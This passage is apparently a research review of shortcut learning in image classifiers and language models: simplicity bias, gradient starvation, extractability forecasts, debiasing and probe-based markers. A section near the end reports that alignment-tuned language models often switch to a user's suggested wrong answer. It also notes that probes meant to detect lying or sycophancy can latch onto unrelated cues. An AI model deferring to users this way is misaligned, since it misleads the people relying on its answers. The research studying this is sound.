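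Hermann and Lampinen then paired each shape with its own colour, so that either variable was enough to predict the label. In trained AlexNet, colour remained almost perfectly decodable. Shape was much less decodable, and in two of the three layers they probed, it was less decodable than in the untrained network. When they paired shape with texture instead, shape was more decodable, and texture fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. The same variable in each pair was more decodable in ResNet-50. Training can thus suppress a variable that predicts the label perfectly.

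Partial correlation with the label did little to protect a variable from suppression. In a further set of runs, one variable determined the label, and a second matched it with a probability between 0.1 (chance) and 0.9. Training generally suppressed the second variable or left it unchanged, and the effect was about the same size across most of the range. Training enhanced the variable only at 0.9, and then only slightly.

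These experiments measured what the networks represented. They did not test how the networks classify pictures in which shape and colour disagree.

### An easy variable against a more reliable one

The smaller task did test this. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 encoded an easy variable, which a network can extract with a single weighted sum. The other 16 encoded a hard one, the exclusive or (XOR) of two numbers, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither number alone gives any information about the XOR, so a network has to combine them.

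Hermann and Lampinen trained small five-layer networks on 256 examples containing an easy variable and a hard one. The hard variable matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy one matched it from 50%, which gives no information about the label, to 100%. They then tested each network on data in which only one of the two variables still predicted the label, and probed the last hidden layer for both variables.

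When the easy variable was unreliable, the networks relied on the hard one. When the easy variable was right 80% of the time, they already relied more on it, although the hard one was right more often. Probes could read the hard variable reliably only when the tests showed that the network was using it, but they could read the easy variable fairly well even when it predicted nothing.

Suppose the hard variable is the core variable and the easy one is a shortcut that is right 80% of the time. A network that uses only the shortcut has 80% accuracy in training conditions and 50% once the shortcut stops predicting the label. A network that uses only the core variable has 90% accuracy in both. The shortcut network's failure is therefore partly visible in-distribution, but only to someone who knows that 90% was possible.

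A stronger probe, with a hidden layer of 64 units and 2,048 training examples, recovered little more of the hard variable. Probes could still read a single input number correctly about 80% of the time, even when the variable it helped make up did not predict the label. If the errors in two such readings are independent, an XOR computed from them is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so a moderate loss of information about the inputs can cause a large loss of information about their XOR.

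The link between losing a variable and failing to generalize is unusually clear here because Hermann and Lampinen kept the architecture and the hard variable fixed and changed only the reliability of the easy one. They measured decodability and behaviour separately, and the two fell together. With reliabilities of 80% and 90%, the variables also disagree on 26% of the training examples, so an engineer who knew about the hard variable could have run the same probe on in-distribution data before any shift.

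The setting is also very small, with 256 training examples, artificial inputs and five runs per condition. Hermann and Lampinen did not change anything inside the hidden layer, so the result is a correlation across conditions. In the one case where they plotted the course of training, the hard variable could be decoded only at chance from the untrained network, so the networks that failed had probably never computed it. In the image experiments, by contrast, shape was decodable before training, and training made it less so.

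### Why training favours the easy variable

This tendency is usually called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a variable's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that variable alone. To test how strong the bias can be, they trained four large image classifiers on images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. All four reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their output scores, while swapping the digits shuffled the scores completely. Yet one of these architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

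Shah and colleagues found that small networks trained on an artificial dataset relied entirely on a simple variable that was right 95% of the time and ignored several complex ones that were always right. The same networks learned the complex variables perfectly once the simple one was removed.

Tests of this kind show that a network doesn't use a variable, but its hidden layers may still encode it. Shah and colleagues also proved that in networks with one hidden layer, training builds large weights on a simple variable but barely moves the weights on a complex one from their random starting values, so the network never learns the complex variable.

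One proposed mechanism is *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Training with cross-entropy changes a network's output score for an example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Before training, p is about 0.5, so this factor is too. If colour alone soon raises p to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, and the signal for learning shape from the same examples is 50 times weaker.

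Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved that in a simplified network with two interacting variables, the stronger one variable is, the less the trained network responds to the other. Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, adds a penalty on the square of the output scores. This stops the network from becoming very confident, so examples it can already classify by colour keep producing useful updates.

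Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits whose colours agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, spectral decoupling 68.4%, and a network trained on grey digits 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colours, it did as badly as the standard network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape outweighed colour when both were present. Unlike the invariance methods, spectral decoupling does not need several training environments, although the settings for all the methods in this comparison were chosen using the test environment.

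Ease and reliability can also be varied separately. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call a variable's reliability *predictivity* and use *availability* for how easily a network can extract the variable from the input. Availability is similar to the extractability measured in pretrained language models. In one experiment, the core variable was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied too heavily on whichever object covered more of the picture, even when that object was the less reliable predictor.

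Hermann and colleagues' theory covers very wide networks with one hidden layer. With ReLU activations, the network is more sensitive to the variable with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the size of the variable's signal and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A variable that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's signal is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other variable's. The result predicts only the direction of the bias, and it rests on several approximations. They also proved that linear networks don't have this bias.

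The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a rule based on shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on colour but saves 0.2 bit per label. Colour is cheaper below 10,000 examples and shape is cheaper above. On coloured digits, the networks moved from one variable to another in the order this calculation predicted.

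The 256 examples in Hermann and Lampinen's task may therefore have favoured the easy variable. But more data can also make it worthwhile for a network to learn a complicated cue, such as a watermark that reveals a picture's source. Shah and colleagues' networks also kept relying on the simple variable when they had enough data to learn the complex ones in its absence. The two results are compatible if a network needs more data to abandon a good shortcut than to learn the core variable without one.

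### Untrained decodability as a forecast

Hermann and Lampinen suggest that probing an untrained network takes little compute and can predict which variables the network will use. In their image experiments, the trained network favoured the variable that was easier to read before training in both pairs. In the binary task, a probe on the untrained network read the easy variable correctly about 75% of the time.

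That is a small number of comparisons, and decodability from an untrained network does not account for how reliably a variable predicts the label. The same binary networks used the hard variable when the easy one was unreliable enough. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found another problem with measuring availability in a dataset of bird photographs. The measure identified a shortcut that the network learned quickly but missed another that it learned later. It also increased with the correlation between shortcut and label, so it did not isolate how easy the shortcut was to extract.

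The order in which networks rely on colour, shape and texture varies between networks. In a 2019 test described in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues gave objects of one class the texture of another. Convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet usually named the texture, while people more often named the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time and found that such classifiers rely mainly on local shape. Medical imaging models depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture, so a forecast would have to start from the particular network and data.

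### Unequal shares of a representation

A network can also seem to have discarded a variable that it still represents weakly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute an easy and a hard variable, each with its own output, so that neither could replace the other. The networks computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy variable accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

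Suppose one neuron outputs 10 or −10 depending on the easy variable, and another outputs 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy variable explains 99% of the variance and the hard one 1%, but a linear probe can decode both without error. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the easy variable could still be decoded perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions. Someone using a marker based on the main directions of variance would have concluded that the hard variable was missing.

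The network also used the hard variable's direction to produce its answer. Shifting the representation along this direction reversed the network's answer about the hard variable and left its other answer unchanged. This took a smaller shift than for the easy variable, so a weakly represented variable may be easier to disturb.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance, since training the hard variable first narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Representation biases* (2025) points to another likely factor, which is that a network can encode a nonlinear variable in many different ways. The pattern has exceptions. In one set of pictures, ResNets learned colour first but gave shape the larger share of the variance.

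If one variable takes up more of a representation than another, that affects what later layers learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, with labels that both variables predicted equally well. When both variables were highly reliable, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A network may therefore keep a weakly represented core variable but not use it.

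### Failures that do not begin with a loss

Some evidence suggests that networks trained on photographs lose useful features. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* describes adding a patch-like shortcut to small photographs and measuring how much each layer contributed to the resulting fall in accuracy. It and the closely related *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) both identify forgetting other useful features as a key mechanism.

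But the same fall can occur when the representation has lost nothing. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid a texture over photographs from ten classes and varied how often the texture matched the class. They kept seven representations fixed, six from pretrained networks and one of raw pixels, and trained only a probe on each to name the object.

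| How often texture matched the class in training | Accuracy when it matched equally often in the test | Accuracy when texture and object disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% |

The representations are the same in every row, so the entire drop in the last column comes from how the probe used them, and retraining the probe can correct it. In a similar experiment with digits, how well shape could be decoded strongly predicted accuracy on conflicting pictures when texture was a weak cue. Decodability cannot explain why accuracy fell as texture became more reliable, because the representations did not change.

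Park and colleagues also trained whole networks. Accuracy on conflicting pictures was 30.5% after training with an uninformative texture, and fell to 4.7% after one more pass through data with a highly predictive texture. Anyone relying on such a check would have to repeat it after every later round of training.

A different failure comes from variables that the network should have ignored. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied background variables that are uncorrelated with the label, so they are not even shortcuts. Suppose background brightness varies at random and a ReLU neuron responds mainly to discs. Each update that strengthens its response to discs also adds some weight on brightness. Updates from squares would cancel this weight, but the neuron outputs zero for most squares and so receives almost no updates from them. A linear neuron receives updates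 from both shapes, so its weight on brightness stays close to zero.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that this process can drive the training loss towards zero while the loss after a shift in the background stays high. The network has learned the core variable and uses it. But a background much darker than in training can push a neuron's input below zero, and the neuron then outputs zero whatever the shape. Shape remains readable on the training pictures and disappears only on the shifted ones, so an in-distribution probe cannot detect the failure.

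Zhang and colleagues have less direct evidence from larger networks. They trained new networks to copy the representations of pretrained models that are robust to distribution shift, such as CLIP. The copies did about as well as the originals in-distribution, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the robustness gap between standard networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain the remaining gap, since a copy should inherit the original's shortcuts. They also observed that neurons in the copies responded to only a few classes, and did so less selectively after a shift, as their account predicts. They conjecture that pretraining on diverse data helps because it makes a network encode irrelevant variables linearly, without removing them.

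## Language models: how easily a cue is read, before and after training

Language models are usually trained in at least two stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. An engineer can measure the network between these stages, when it has learned a great deal about language but nothing yet about the task. For image classifiers, decodability in the untrained network roughly predicted which variable training would favour. Decodability in a pretrained network might be a better predictor, because fine-tuning starts from what the network already represents.

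Early findings about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, seemed to contradict each other. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, after fine-tuning on a standard dataset for this task called MNLI, predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". It was relying on word overlap, because every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In MNLI, 90% of the pairs with this overlap are labeled "entailment", meaning that the premise implies the hypothesis. BERT followed this shortcut even though the other 10% contradict it, and even though probes could read the core variable, who did what to whom, from its representations with more than 90% accuracy.

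In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a network relies on the core variable or the shortcut depends on how easily it can extract one compared with the other, and on how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut.

### Comparing the core variable with the shortcut

Lovering and colleagues call the core variable the *target feature*, t, and the shortcut the *spurious feature*, s. Each is either present or absent in an example, and the label is "yes" exactly when t is present. Their training sets begin with equal numbers of examples that contain both features and examples that contain neither, so s is present exactly when t is. They then add examples that contain s without t, which are labeled "no". The *s-only rate* is the share of these examples in the training set. If 20 of 2,000 training sentences contain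 only the shortcut, the rate is 1%.

They measure extractability as description length, in bits. The *relative extractability* of the core variable is the ratio

MDL(s) / MDL(t)

where MDL stands for minimum description length. A ratio above 1 means that the core variable is easier to extract than the shortcut. In one of their datasets, BERT needed 150 bits for the core variable and only 12 for the shortcut, so the ratio was 0.08. In another it needed 299 bits for the core variable and 3,421 for the shortcut, a ratio of 11.4.

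Lovering and colleagues trained all of the network's weights to detect each variable, unlike in a usual probe, where the network is frozen. The number therefore reflects how quickly the pretrained network can learn to report the variable. The measurement comes before fine-tuning on the task but is itself a series of small fine-tuning runs, which probably makes it a better forecast than a probe on fixed activations would be. It also requires examples that separate the two variables, so an engineer has to know what the shortcut is and collect some exceptions to it, even to forecast the result of training on data with no exceptions. For this reason, the ratio is not a marker in the strict sense.

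The first test used sequences of ten numbers and a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the core variable was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples contained the shortcut alone. When the core variable was whether the first number equalled the last, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept misclassifying examples with the shortcut alone even when they made up a large part of its training data. The description length for this variable was 398 kilobits, about twice what 200,000 one-bit labels would take, because the classifiers trained on the first small blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes. The very low ratios are therefore more useful as a ranking than as exact quantities.

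### Twenty grammar datasets

The main experiment used English sentences that Lovering and colleagues generated from templates. The networks had to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the core variable was whether the sentence obeyed a given rule. One rule was that a verb must agree with its subject, and a possible shortcut was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The teachers of the lawyer sing" obeys the rule and contains the shortcut, "the teachers of the lawyers sings" does neither, and "the teachers of the lawyer sings" contains only the shortcut. The other rules governed words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context, and sentences such as "I know what you recognized", in which the verb's object is missing. Other shortcuts included sentence length, tense and particular words.

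The researchers combined rules, shortcuts and sentence structures to make 20 datasets. They fine-tuned the network on each dataset at seven s-only rates from 0 to 50% and recorded the lowest rate at which its F-score (a standard measure of accuracy) on the test sentences was above 0.99. They computed the rank correlation between this rate and extractability across the datasets.

| Network | Ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone |
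|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

The negative correlations for the ratio mean that a network needed fewer exceptions when the core variable was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. BERT and T5 could learn the core variable, since they did so almost perfectly in all 20 datasets when detecting it in isolation, so inability to learn it doesn't explain their failures. In datasets with a high ratio, networks used the core variable even without any exceptions in training.

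How easily the core variable (here, a grammatical feature) can be extracted is by itself a poor predictor of whether the network will use it. In BERT, the core variable's description length varied only from 93 to 443 bits across the datasets, while the shortcut's varied from 12 to 3,421 bits. Most of the variation in the ratio therefore came from the shortcut, and for RoBERTa the shortcut's description length alone predicted the outcome about as well as the ratio did. The result might be different for datasets whose core variables differed more in difficulty.

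In a second analysis, Lovering and colleagues correlated the ratio with the average F-score across s-only rates, so a positive correlation now supports the hypothesis. The correlation was 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. It was only 0.14 for a recurrent network that started with just pretrained word vectors. That network could learn only 11 of the 20 core variables in isolation, and comparing two cues is of little use if the network cannot learn one of them.

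Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a network to use a variable. Something else, such as how often a construction occurs in the pretraining text, could make a variable both easy to extract and likely to be used. They suggest training a network on an intermediate task that makes the core variable easier to extract, then checking whether fine-tuning on the original data gives a different result.

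### Facts that fine-tuning can build on

More recent evidence comes from ordinary probes on frozen networks. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started with facts a language model had already learned, such as the continent of each place. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tuned the model to give the animal for some places without mentioning continents. A model that learns "crab" for Paris can give the right answer for Munich only by using what it had already learned about the two cities.

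Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could predict a place's continent from the model's representation of that place. They repeated the procedure for 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters, in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with the model's accuracy on new subjects after fine-tuning, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could state the original facts, the number of answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appeared in a large collection of pretraining text.

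The probe predicted generalization better than the model's own answers did. The model's ability to state the original facts correlated with generalization at 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe. The probe also partly predicted which mistakes the model would make. For example, if a fine-tuned model wrongly answers "zebra" for Munich, the error corresponds to Asia. In an analysis that divided the credit for each error among several explanations, the probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

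The probe used only the 16 directions along which the representations varied most, so it could miss a relation that accounts for little of the variance, as such measures did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. That may be an advantage here, because new classifiers in those experiments tended to rely on the variable that accounted for more of the variance.

Mehri and Schütze did not set a shortcut against a core variable, and their new subjects came from the same relations as the training subjects. Their result therefore concerns whether fine-tuning will build on a variable at all, not which of two competing variables it will favor. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone (2025)* discusses a failure in which a prominent variable interferes with recall. A model whose representations are strongly separated by language may learn a fact in one language and be unable to recall it in another. The paper proposes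 that language identity dominates the representation when it is both informative about the answer and easy to extract. Reliability and ease of extraction played a similar role for the variables in image classifiers.

### Debiased models that encode the shortcut more strongly

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a shortcut was easier to extract from networks that relied on it less. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way and with several *debiasing* methods, which aim to reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to detect whether all the words of the hypothesis occurred in the premise.

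They report *compression*, the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a model divided by the labels' description length. Higher compression means that the overlap is easier to extract. They tested behaviour on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat the overlap shortcut. The accuracies below are for the pairs in which the words overlap but the premise does not imply the hypothesis.

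| Network | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Strong debiasing | 4.9 | 74.0% |

Fine-tuning made the shortcut easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still. All the debiasing methods in this comparison increased both compression and accuracy. For a narrower shortcut, in which the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, the same strong method raised compression from 3.2 to 4.7 and accuracy from 6.5% to 57.6%. The figures are averages over five training runs. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 points for word overlap, but the increase in compression was large compared with its variation.

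Debiasing increased extractability mostly for the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed the networks for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, and found little difference on average between debiased and ordinarily fine-tuned networks.

Across three datasets and several shortcuts, the correlation between a shortcut's extractability and the improvement in behaviour was positive in six of seven comparisons, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 in the other, for negation words in MNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight networks, so the individual values are uncertain. A network can also improve without encoding the shortcut more strongly. On SNLI, another inference dataset, ordinary fine-tuning gave a compression of 4.6 for word overlap and an accuracy of 48.4% on the misleading pairs, while two debiased networks had lower compression, 4.2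 and 4.1, and higher accuracy, 62.0% and 55.7%.

### Why the sign changes

Lovering and colleagues compared different shortcuts in the same pretrained network and found that the network was more likely to adopt a shortcut that was easy to read from its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov compared networks after training on the same shortcut and found that most of the networks that relied on it less encoded it more. The findings are compatible because a network may have to represent a shortcut to correct for it.

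Suppose an early layer produces a similarity score for two sentences that depends partly on their meaning and partly on the words they share. If the score is 3 and shared words contribute 2, a later layer can subtract 2 to recover the part due to meaning, but only if it has separate information about the overlap. A network that predicts "entailment" whenever the score is high would have less need of that information.

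The debiasing method in the table's last row gives a more specific reason. It trains a small, weak model alongside the main one, on the assumption that the weak model will mostly learn shortcuts. The loss on each example is

−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the debiasing. Examples that the weak model already gets right count for less.

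Consider 1,000 training pairs with full word overlap in a two-label task, 900 labelled "entailment" and 100 labelled "not entailment". A weak model that uses only overlap gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for every pair. With γ = 1, each entailment has a weight of 0.1 and each exception a weight of 0.9. Both groups have a total weight of 90, so overlap no longer favours either label. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81 and the totals are 9 and 81, so "not entailment" has 90% of the total weight. Overlap now predicts "not entailment" as well as it originally predicted "entailment", and training encourages the main model to encode it as much as before.

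When Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4, overlap became easier to extract, as this calculation suggests it should. However, they did not test the explanation, and they did not erase or swap the encoding of overlap to see how the network used it. The accuracies in the table don't show how the network used overlap either, because they cover only pairs for which "not entailment" is correct. A network that had learned to treat overlap as evidence for "not entailment" would do well on those pairs even if it ignored who did what to whom.

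### Readable variables that make no difference

How easily a variable can be extracted after training helps predict behaviour only if the task depends on that variable. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, studied retrieval models, which turn a question and a collection of documents into lists of numbers and return the documents whose numbers best match the question's. They trained 25 retrieval models, each from a different version of BERT. The versions differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They measured how easily a probe could extract a person's gender and occupation from the representation of a biography.

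Retrieval training made both gender and occupation easier to extract. Compression rose by 9 to 47% for gender and 19 to 38% for occupation, depending on the starting network. Neither variable's compression was related to a model's performance on two widely used sets of search questions. But models from which gender was easier to extract did better on a subset of questions that specified a gender, such as one asking for a country's first female prime minister.

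Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then erased gender by removing one linear direction after another. Performance fell by about 5 points on questions that specified a gender and did not change on neutral questions about people. The models had therefore used gender where it was relevant. They also did better on questions about one gender than the other, and this difference remained after the erasure, so it probably came from the questions or the documents. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, in which how easily gender could be extracted predicted gender bias in two other tasks, classifying biographies and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

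Networks can also behave very differently when the same variables are equally readable in each. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models? (2026)* compares models that recognise an author's style, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different ways of scoring the similarity of two texts. One scoring method gave four times the performance of another, but linear probes for stylistic variables such as word length, capitalization and punctuation gave almost identical results at every layer. These variables were already readable in the pretrained network, so the difference in performance more likely came from how the models used them.

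### The angle between the shortcut and the core variable

A network may encode a shortcut along a direction that has little effect on its answer. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to measure this by training one linear probe for the task label and another for the shortcut. Each probe has a list of weights, w_c for the label and w_s for the shortcut, which defines a direction in the representation. Their alignment is

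|cos(w_c, w_s)| = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

The alignment is 0 if the directions w_s and w_c are at right angles and 1 if they lie on the same line. Suppose the shortcut moves a representation 10 units along w_s, and the output uses a score measured along w_c. The score changes by 3 units if the alignment is 0.3 and by 1 unit if it is 0.1.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. In one experiment, the negative reviews in the biased training examples were in capitals and the positive ones in lower case. In another, each review began with a speaker label that revealed the answer. A third experiment used word overlap in MNLI as the shortcut. Singh varied the share of training examples that followed the shortcut and measured the alignment throughout training. The *robustness gap* was accuracy on test examples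 that followed the shortcut minus accuracy on those that did not.

With no capitalization bias in training, Llama classified 93.2% of unaltered reviews correctly. When 99% of the training reviews followed the shortcut, accuracy fell to 49.0% and the robustness gap reached 51 points. Alignment in the deeper layers rose early in training and stayed near 0.27. For the speaker labels, alignment was much lower and the gap was smaller, at 30 points, although a probe could decode the labels almost perfectly. Singh concludes that alignment is a better warning than decodability alone.

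The comparison with word overlap is less favourable. In Llama, the alignment for overlap was about the same as for the speaker labels, between about 0.1 and 0.15, but the gap was only 15 points. In a separate set of runs, the alignment for speaker labels ended below 0.01 in both models, yet the gaps were 14.0 and 11.5 points, close to the 15.0 and 13.0 for overlap. Low alignment therefore did not mean the shortcut was harmless. Singh gives no correlation coefficient, and the probes for film reviews used only 100 examples, which makes their directions imprecise.

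Alignment was better at predicting whether a particular remedy would work. When Singh added a penalty on alignment to the training loss, accuracy without the shortcut rose by 10 points for capitalization and overlap in both models. It did not improve for speaker labels, where there was almost no alignment to remove. The network must have relied on speaker labels in some way that the angle between two linear probes does not capture.

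### Probes and fine-tuning can favour different variables

When two variables both predict the label, a probe on a frozen network and a fine-tuned network can also rely on different ones. Suppose every training passage in one class is Spanish code and every passage in the other is English prose. A classifier can then learn to use either the language or the presence of code, and testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which it learned. When 37 properties of text were paired this way in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, a single number for each property, its *feature strength*, predicted most results. The difference between two strengths gives the expected margin, as with chess ratings. Strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted which property a classifier would rely on in a new pair 92% of the time for fine-tuning and 97% for linear probes.

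But the two sets of strengths agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63 when the probe read an average over the whole passage. Averaging favoured properties that change the activations throughout the text over a single inserted word or symbol, which barely changes the average but which fine-tuning could still pick up. Measurements at the position just before the model's answer matched fine-tuning better, with a correlation of about 0.85. Whether a statement was false and whether a reply was sycophantic were among the weakest properties for both methods, so a classifier meant to detect lying or sycophancy could easily learn something else that happened to accompany it.

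This may help explain why Lovering and colleagues' ratio worked as well as it did. They let the whole network adapt when they measured extractability, so their measure could capture cues that fine-tuning finds easily but a probe on averaged activations would miss.

### Measurements that later training makes out of date

A measurement on the pretrained network can also come too early. After pretraining, developers usually apply *alignment tuning*, which trains the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models before and after this stage. Each model was given multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that a wrong answer seems right, and was scored on how often it switched from a correct answer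 to the one the cue suggested.

In four of the five families, the pretrained model switched less than 4% as often as its tuned counterpart. The pretrained Llama model did so on 11 questions and the tuned one on about 5,950. The fifth family, Qwen, switched more often before tuning than after.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a direction in the activations that separated prompts on which the tuned model gave in from prompts on which it resisted. They scored this separation from 0.5 (chance) to 1. For a user's suggested answer, the average score in the four other families was 0.83 after tuning. In the pretrained models, a direction learned for the same sets of prompts scored 0.70, or 0.54 with the suggestion removed from the prompts. For five other kinds of cue, the average was 0.73 after tuning, but only 0.54 before tuning, or 0.52 with the cue removed. Measuring the pretrained models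 would therefore have given some warning about suggested answers, but almost none about the other cues.

The pretrained models may not have discarded the cues. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the activations could distinguish the prompts on which the tuned model would later follow the cue, but not whether a probe could detect that a cue was present. After tuning, the direction also affected the model's answers. Subtracting it from the activations restored the correct answer in 7 to 20% of the cases in which a cue had misled the model, compared with less than 5% for a random direction.

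An early measurement is most useful for forecasting the next stage of training, and only if an engineer compares the core variable with a specific shortcut. If the shortcut is much easier to extract, the training data will probably need many examples where the shortcut fails. After fine-tuning, the network may be following an easily extracted shortcut, correcting for it or ignoring it, and an engineer needs a causal test to find out which.

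## Image classifiers whose compressed classes forecast poor transfer

An engineer has to name a cue before forecasting whether a language model will adopt it. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for markers of poor generalization that don't require naming a cue. Using only in-distribution images, they measured how an image classifier arranges its training classes in its last hidden layer. They then tested how well a new classifier could use the same layer to recognise new kinds of object. Networks that had compressed their training classes into fewer dimensions usually did worse.

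### Classes as clouds of points

A layer with 512 neurons turns each picture into 512 numbers, the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. The pictures of one class form a cloud of points. A network that sorts discs from squares only has to keep the two clouds apart, so training can shrink each cloud without causing errors. Suppose two networks sort the shapes perfectly, but the first moves every disc to the same point, while the second keeps large and small discs at opposite ends of the cloud. A probe trained on the frozen networks to tell large discs from small ones can succeed on the second but can only guess on the first.

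Chou and colleagues describe the clouds with a theory of how easily a flat boundary can separate them. Imagine replacing the 512 numbers with a smaller set of randomly weighted sums of them. With enough sums the clouds stay separable, and with too few they overlap. The critical number, N_crit, is the smallest number of sums at which a flat boundary can still separate the clouds at least half the time. It is small when the classes are easy to separate, and it depends on three properties of the clouds:

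N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of clouds. The *effective dimension* D is roughly the number of independent directions in which the pictures of a class differ. The *effective radius* R is the size of those differences relative to the distance from zero to the cloud's centre. All three properties depend mostly on the points that determine where a boundary can go, and less on points deep inside a cloud.

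With two clouds, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is about 11. Halving D reduces it to 5.6, and halving R instead reduces it to 4.4. Flatter and smaller clouds are therefore easier to separate.

The *effective utility* Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed a class more than it needs to in order to separate it. If a cloud shrinks towards a single point without changing shape, D stays the same and R approaches zero, so 1/R² grows without limit. N_crit cannot fall to zero, because separating even single points takes some dimensions, so Ψ approaches zero.

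A low effective dimension thus helps with the training classes. Chou and colleagues found that it goes with worse performance on new ones.

### Ten familiar classes, then new ones

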